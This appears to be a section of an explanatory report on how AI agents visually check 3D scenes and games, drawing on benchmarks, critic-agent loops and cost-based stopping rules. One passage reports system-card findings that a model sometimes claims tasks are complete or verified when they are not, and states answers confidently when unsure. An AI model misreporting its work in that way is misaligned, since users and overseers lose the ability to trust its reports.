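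How much a critic adds depends on whether it misses the same faults as the builder. Suppose each notices 34% of faults, like GPT-5 without a reference. If their misses are unrelated, both overlook a fault 0.66 × 0.66 = 44% of the time, so together they catch 56%. If they miss exactly the same faults, they still catch only 34%, with twice as much checking.

Lu and colleagues had a judge model review each verdict on their game footage. The judge received the frame along with the first model's verdict and reasoning, and could confirm or overturn the verdict. When GPT-4.1 mini judged its own answers, the share of flagged frames with a real bug fell from 50% to 47%, and overall accuracy stayed at 72%. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the share rose to 55% and accuracy to 74%. Adding a judge roughly doubled the time and cost.

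GPT-5 mini did worse than GPT-4.1 mini when it had to find the bugs itself: only 35% of the frames it flagged contained a bug. A model can apparently be poor at finding faults and still be useful for checking another model's reports. The study covered only one game and small models, but it gives some support for using a critic from a different model family or generation.

The judge in that study saw the first model's reasoning, which may have swayed it. For a scene, it seems safer to give the critic only the user's request and the stills at first, and to show it the builder's account after it has written down what it sees. Specific questions are also better than asking whether the picture looks right. For the raccoons, the critic could identify every object that touches or covers each animal. For the windows, it could say what each one is attached to.

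A critic can also be too lenient or too harsh. GPT-5 seldom reported faults in clean pictures but missed two thirds of the real ones, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview with a reference often reported faults in clean pictures but missed fewer real ones. The user can test a critic by planting a few faults, such as a window moved one unit off the wall, and counting how many it reports. The critic should also review an untouched version, to show how often it reports faults that aren't there. An agent can run this test on itself before it relies on its own reviews.

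One review of a scene like Karpathy's costs about 10 cents at Claude Opus 5's prices. A sheet of 16 small stills and one full-size side view take 7,475 tokens, or about 4 cents. A 500-token answer adds just over a cent, and 2,000 tokens of reasoning add another 5. The critic doesn't need the builder's long conversation, so there is no cost for rereading it. Most of the expense comes from the repairs made after the review.

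### Matt Shumer's loop

The AI investor Matt Shumer made the critic central to a far more expensive project. In the week of Karpathy's test, he had Claude Opus 5 build a browser shooter in the style of *Call of Duty*, a big-budget series of war games. Kobsik reports that Shumer published the code and the prompt as Claude-of-Duty.

The prompt has three paragraphs, according to 新智元. The first sets *Call of Duty* as the standard for the shooter, from the surface textures to the physics. Under the second, the main agent must give each task to a specialist sub-agent and keep repeating the process. Under the third, another sub-agent acts as critic and must send the work back until it meets the standard and amazes all the agents.

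The method is called the Gauntlet Loop. The main agent first divides the game into parts small enough to judge separately, such as a gun's metal surface or its recoil. A sub-agent builds a part, and the critic compares it with the real game, names the largest remaining difference and rejects the work. The sub-agent then tries again. The user supplies only the goal and the standard, and the agents decide how to meet them.

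Naming the largest difference gives the builder something definite to change, and judging small parts makes it harder for a good overall impression to hide a bad detail. An ambitious outside standard is meant to keep the agents from accepting their work too soon. But the prompt only names a game and a level of quality, and 新智元 doesn't say whether the critic had pictures of *Call of Duty* to compare with. Without them, it would have to rely on its memory of the game. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a matching picture would be better, at least for finding faults.

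Comparison with a famous game also helps a critic judge appearance more than correctness. A critic that compares metal surfaces may recommend more scratches on a gun without ever checking whether the player can walk through a wall. For the Tolkien scene, a drawing of a hobbit's house could help the critic judge how the windows should sit in the turf, but not whether Bilbo's walk looks natural.

The 690 million tokens and $423 in 新智元's report appear to refer to Shumer's game. That is about 61 cents per million tokens, close to the 50 cents Anthropic charges Claude Opus 5 users for rereading stored material, so most of the tokens were probably old context that the agents repeatedly reread. The $423 is about 42 times Karpathy's budget.

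Shumer's game drew a large audience and many imitators, but it doesn't show how much the critic contributed. Measuring that would require running the same prompt without a critic, at the same cost, and comparing several games from each version. As far as the reports show, the critic and the builder were also both instances of Claude Opus 5, so they could have missed the same faults in every round if they tend to overlook the same things.

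## How much visual feedback improves the result, and when to stop

*GameDevBench* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested what visual feedback adds by giving agents the same 333 tasks in Godot, a free game engine, with and without help in looking at their work. With that help, one model's success rate rose from 41.1% to 52.0%, but most models gained much less.

### Screenshots and recordings in GameDevBench

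The tasks come from online tutorials for game developers. An agent receives a project folder and an instruction, such as to build a 3D scene with a water surface, exactly five green spheres near it, and a camera at a stated position with all five in view. A test program then checks the conditions inside the engine, so nobody has to judge a picture. The average solution changes 114 lines of code.

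The researchers varied how much help the agents had with seeing their results. In the basic condition, an agent could run Godot and open images, but had to work out how to make those images. In another, it had a tool that took screenshots of the Godot editor, the window in which a developer arranges objects. In a third, its instructions explained how to record the running game. Some agents got both the tool and the instructions.

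| Model | No added feedback | Editor screenshots | Recorded video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.1% | – | – | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.4% | 45.4% | 46.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | – | – | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36.9% | 37.8% | 43.2% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.8% | – | – | 34.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.9% | – | – | 20.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% | 15.6% | 18.6% | 16.5% |
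| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.4% | – | – | 5.1% |

GPT-5.4 solved 36 more tasks with both kinds of help. Chance could explain many of the smaller differences, since a score based on 333 tasks can easily move by two or three points. The harness sometimes mattered more than the pictures. Gemini 3 Flash scored 45.4% in Google's harness and 30.3% in OpenHands, probably because OpenHands' editing tools did not suit the model.

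All three models that tried each kind of help separately did best with recordings alone. Recordings show the view from the game's own camera, which the editor screenshot does not, so the advantage may come from that view rather than from seeing movement. The recording instructions also explained how to save a single picture of the running game, and the agents usually cut their videos into stills with a short program before looking at them. An agent limited to stills, like the one that built Karpathy's scene, can also check the view from the game's camera.

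Even with both kinds of help, the agents had more trouble with visual tasks. On average they solved 51.4% of tasks about game rules and behaviour, 38.4% about 3D graphics, 33.0% about 2D graphics and 32.0% about menus and other on-screen controls. They often picked the wrong pictures for an animation, such as a walking figure instead of an attacking one.

Better visual perception would prevent only some of the failures. Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the failed tasks of the four best setups by fault, and a task could have more than one. In 63.4% of the failed tasks, an object was missing or attached to the wrong parent in the project. The camera was wrong in 17.1%, and the animation was wrong in 17.8%.

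### Does the gain come from looking or from revising?

When GPT-5.4 had both kinds of help, its median token use also rose from 188,000 to 865,000 per task, and its median cost rose from 16 to 52 cents. Some of its improvement may come from the extra work rather than the pictures.

An earlier experiment separated the effect of audio-visual feedback from that of revision alone. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Multi-Agent Game Generation and Evaluation via Audio-Visual Recordings*, had nine models write five simple games and five animations in JavaScript, then revise them for up to 20 rounds. The system, AVR-Agent, treated the coding models as text-only, so in half the setups a second model watched a recording with sound and described the result to them. In the other half, the coding model revised without this description.

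The final version beat the first draft in 64.7% of comparisons, so revising helped. But versions made with the recordings were not measurably better than versions made without them, with odds of winning 1.01 times as high. Choosing the best of five or ten first drafts, however, multiplied the odds of winning by 1.32, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%.

The watching model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, is small and may have been too weak for the task, and the coding model depended entirely on its description. It also helped to judge the results, together with a larger text model. The two judges almost never rated a broken animation above a working one, but they rated generated games above good human-made ones about a third of the time, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

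In GameDevBench, the coding model looked at the pictures itself, and most models improved. But the amount of work also changed, as it did with the later playtesting systems, so it is still unknown how much of the improvement came from looking.

### Three rounds of revision in GameAnything

All the models in GameDevBench have newer successors. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several of these successors in November for *GameAnything*, though not Claude Opus 5. The agents had to add something new to an existing game, such as Minecraft or Stardew Valley, based on text, pictures, a video or a mixture. Each agent made one attempt at each of 125 such tasks, with two hours per task. In another 80 tasks, the agents had to change content that already worked.

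Claude Fable 5.2 scored 84.1 out of 100 on the building tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came next with 59.2, and five of the nine agents scored below 40. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also the judge, which could favour Anthropic's models. However, its scores on 40 submissions correlated closely with people's (0.87), and it ranked six models in the same order as people did.

Every agent scored higher for putting the right things into the game than for making them work. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scored 85.9 for content and 82.9 for playability. The gap averaged about 4.5 points across the nine agents, which is small compared with the differences between agents but consistent with the results for 3D games in GameXpert-Bench, where playability suffered more than looks.

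Pictures of the goal also helped. When Wu and colleagues withheld the reference material but kept the written instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5's visual quality score fell by 14.9 points on a set of 40 tasks, while playability did not clearly change. Someone who wants a particular kind of hobbit's house may get a closer match by giving the agent a picture of one.

Three agents then revised their work for three rounds. In each round, the harness replayed the agent's recorded inputs, a critic agent reviewed the replay, and the original agent had up to an hour to respond. The table gives the score after each round and the total development cost per task up to that point.

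| Agent | First version | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.2 ($1.84) | 63.7 ($2.85) | 68.0 ($4.09) | 69.7 ($5.16) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.4 ($0.26) | 52.5 ($0.65) | 55.3 ($1.18) | 59.1 ($1.72) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 35.2 ($0.35) | 36.0 ($0.76) | 44.4 ($1.30) | 50.0 ($1.90) |

For Claude Sonnet 5.5, improvement became more expensive with each round. Each additional point cost about 22 cents in the first round, 29 in the second and 63 in the third. For Qwen3.8-Flash, the cost fell from about 51 cents a point in the first round to only 6 in the second, so a user who stopped after the first round would have missed nearly all of the improvement. This may be partly because, on most tasks, the first round lasted only 40 minutes and agents didn't have the notes from earlier tasks that they had in later rounds.

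Using a better model was often better value than adding more revision. After three rounds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $5.16 per task and scored 69.7, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 84.1 on its first attempt for $5.96. Qwen3.8-Flash cost $1.90 after three rounds and still scored lower than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first attempt, which cost 26 cents. But after three rounds, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nearly matched Claude Sonnet 5.5's first attempt at a slightly lower cost.

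These gains combine the effects of the critic's feedback, the extra working time and the notes from earlier tasks. Wu and colleagues did not run a version with the same extra time but no critic.

### When an agent checks too much

More checking can also make a scene worse. In the RefGlitch-Bench tests, GPT-5 reported a fault in about 5% of clean pictures. If an agent with that error rate inspects 20 clean stills and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. It may then change something that was right.

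Any change can damage something else. Across the agents in GameAnything, 14.3% of edits to how a game behaves achieved the requested change but damaged unrelated content, compared with 2.1% of edits to appearance. Late in a project, recolouring a door is therefore safer than rewriting how Bilbo walks.

Anthropic writes in *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, a guide for developers, that the model verifies its own work without being told. It recommends deleting instructions such as "use a subagent to verify" from old prompts, because they make this model check too much. Anthropic reports that deleting them saves tokens with no loss in quality, but gives no figures.

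The advice does not apply to every model. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends asking Claude to verify its answer against stated criteria before it finishes, and reports that this reliably catches errors, especially in code and mathematics. It names Claude Opus 5 as the exception, so a user who switches to another model may need to put the instruction back.

Anthropic also removed more than 80% of its own standing instructions in Claude Code for models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. This is weak evidence about 3D scenes, because a coding evaluation may not detect a window that hangs in the air.

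According to a customer's account in Anthropic's launch announcement, Claude Opus 5 checked its web pages in a browser at desktop and phone widths without being asked. It found a product hidden below the visible part of the phone page and a checkout button off the screen, and fixed both. An agent can see either fault in a single screenshot if it chooses the right width.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives more systematic results from tests before release. In one test, the model had to analyse a dataset that contained a planted flaw, such as missing values, or came with code that handled the data wrongly. It noticed the problem every time. In another, a job kept failing on a group of computers, and a hasty investigation would have led the model to take a healthy machine out of service. It reached the right conclusion on every problem.

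Anthropic also ran about 3,200 automated investigations of the model's behavior, which measured, among other things, how often it claims a task is complete or verified when it is not. Overall, Claude Opus 5 misled users about as often as three other Claude models, or less often, and it was much better at admitting its own careless work. But Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model stated an answer confidently when it was unsure.

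None of these tests required the model to find a fault in a moving scene. They give more reason to believe its account of the checks it ran than to believe it would notice a gap behind a window.

Anthropic's advice concerns general reminders to check again, and it doesn't rule out telling the agent what to check and giving it the tools to do so. According to the same prompting guide, the model's vision works best when it has tools to crop images and verify its work visually, and Anthropic considers such tools more cost-effective than extra reasoning alone. Telling the agent to "double-check the scene" probably adds little, but "every window must touch the wall, and the side camera must show it" gives it a requirement it may not have thought of.

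It is harder to decide whether to add a critic agent, because Anthropic suggests telling Claude Opus 5 not to use sub-agents to double-check its work but also praises its results in teams where one instance writes and another verifies. A small job such as moving a few windows does not justify a critic. For a long animation, the user can plant faults to test whether a critic catches anything the builder misses.

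### Deciding whether to pay for another round

OpenAI advises developers who use GPT-5.5 for long tasks to define what counts as success and when the model should stop. For a visual task, they can base the stopping rule on whether the likely improvement from another round justifies the resources it would use.

Suppose a scene has n faults left. A round of checking and repair finds and fixes each one with probability p, and each fix is worth v dollars to the user. On average, the round fixes np faults, worth npv dollars. But a repair may also create a new fault. If that happens with probability q, and the new fault is as bad as the old one, the expected gain falls to np(1 − q)v. With a cost of c dollars per round, the agent should continue while

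np(1 − q)v > c

The cost c includes the pictures, the repairs, and any time a person spends waiting or reading. A round that starts with n faults leaves n(1 − p(1 − q)) on average, so the next round can improve the result less.

In this example with invented numbers, a scene starts with 8 faults, and fixing each one is worth $1. Each round of visual feedback costs 80 cents and finds and fixes half of the remaining faults, but one repair in ten creates a new fault.

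| Round | Faults at the start | Expected repairs | Expected gain | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | $3.60 | $0.80 | Run it |
| 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | $1.98 | $0.80 | Run it |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | $1.09 | $0.80 | Run it |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.7 | $0.60 | $0.80 | Stop |

The agent stops after three rounds, having spent $2.40, with one or two faults probably left in the scene. If each fix were worth only 50 cents, it would stop after two rounds. If each were worth $20, as it might be on a page that sells something, it would run eight rounds. By this rule, it can be reasonable to leave a fault such as a floating window in a scene made for fun.

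Estimating n is difficult because nobody knows how many faults remain. Deliberately adding faults to the scene gives a rough estimate. If a check finds 6 of 10 added faults and 6 real ones, it catches about 60% of faults, so the scene probably had about 10 real faults and about 4 remain.

Comparing two separate reviews also gives an estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose the first review finds 6 faults and the second finds 5, and 3 of these are the same. The second review caught half of the first one's faults, so its 5 faults are probably about half of the total, which makes 10. Together the reviews found 8, so about 2 remain. The estimate from planted faults is too low if the real faults are harder to spot than the planted ones, and the estimate from two reviews is too low if the reviewers tend to overlook the same things.

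The rule applies to each kind of check separately. If the front camera cannot show the gap behind a window, p is zero for that fault no matter how many rounds the agent runs, and the money is better spent on a different check.

Qwen3.8-Flash's results suggest that one poor round isn't enough reason to stop. A more cautious version of the rule is to stop after two rounds in a row that weren't worth running, and to change the cameras, the times or the method between them.

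The harness should enforce a spending limit whatever the agent decides. Anthropic's software kit for building agents has a `max_budget_usd` setting for this. According to Anthropic, only two older Claude models track how much of their context window is left, so the harness also has to track this for Claude Opus 5. It should reserve enough of the budget to repeat the main checks after the last repair. The GameAnything harness keeps a list of requirements and marks any that used to work and now fail, so that the agent tests them again. If the last round made the scene worse, the agent should deliver the version from before that round.

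### What to ask for before accepting the work

"The scene is finished" tells a user nothing about how the agent looked at it. In GameAnything, every agent had to submit a guide to finding the new content, two to four recordings of its inputs and three to six screenshots. Someone who sets an agent a visual task can ask for a similar package:

- **The checks it ran on the final version, with their results.** A list of distances between windows and wall is more useful than a statement that the windows look right. Checks on an earlier version do not count, because a later repair may have undone them.
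- **The stills, each with its time and camera.** The user can then see which parts of the story the agent looked at and which angles it never tried.
- **What it did not test, and the faults it knows about.** This should include anything odd that it did on purpose, so that the user can disagree.

For the Tolkien scene, a useful report might read as follows (the details are invented):

> I viewed the final version at 16 moments, 3.75 seconds apart, from the story, side and overhead cameras. All six windows are within 0.02 units of the turf. Bilbo fades out at 0:41 on purpose. I did not test the sound or phones, or check whether the insects' flight looks natural.

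The user knows from this that a fault lasting half a second could easily have gone unseen between two stills, and that the fade is a choice they can accept or reject.

The report should record actions and results. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 may decline to write out its reasoning word for word, and suggests asking for a short summary of what it did. An instruction that Anthropic recommends for agents that handle payments also suits a 3D scene. It lets Claude say it did a check only if a tool result from the same session shows it, and requires Claude to say plainly if it skipped a required check.

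The user should then spend a few minutes with the result, even when the agent supplies good evidence. The evaluation in GameAnything shows why, since its scores moved closer to people's judgments when Wu and colleagues added independent play and a step that settled disagreements.

The user can watch a one-minute animation once at normal speed, with the sound on and without pausing, then watch it again while following one character's feet. If the camera moves freely, they should look at the house from the side. In a game, they should play past the opening, walk into a wall, press two keys at once and try the screen that appears after winning. They should do all this on the kind of device the audience will use.

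If the user finds a floating window in a still that the agent called clean, the other stills need to be checked again. The most useful complaint names the object and the time and includes a screenshot.
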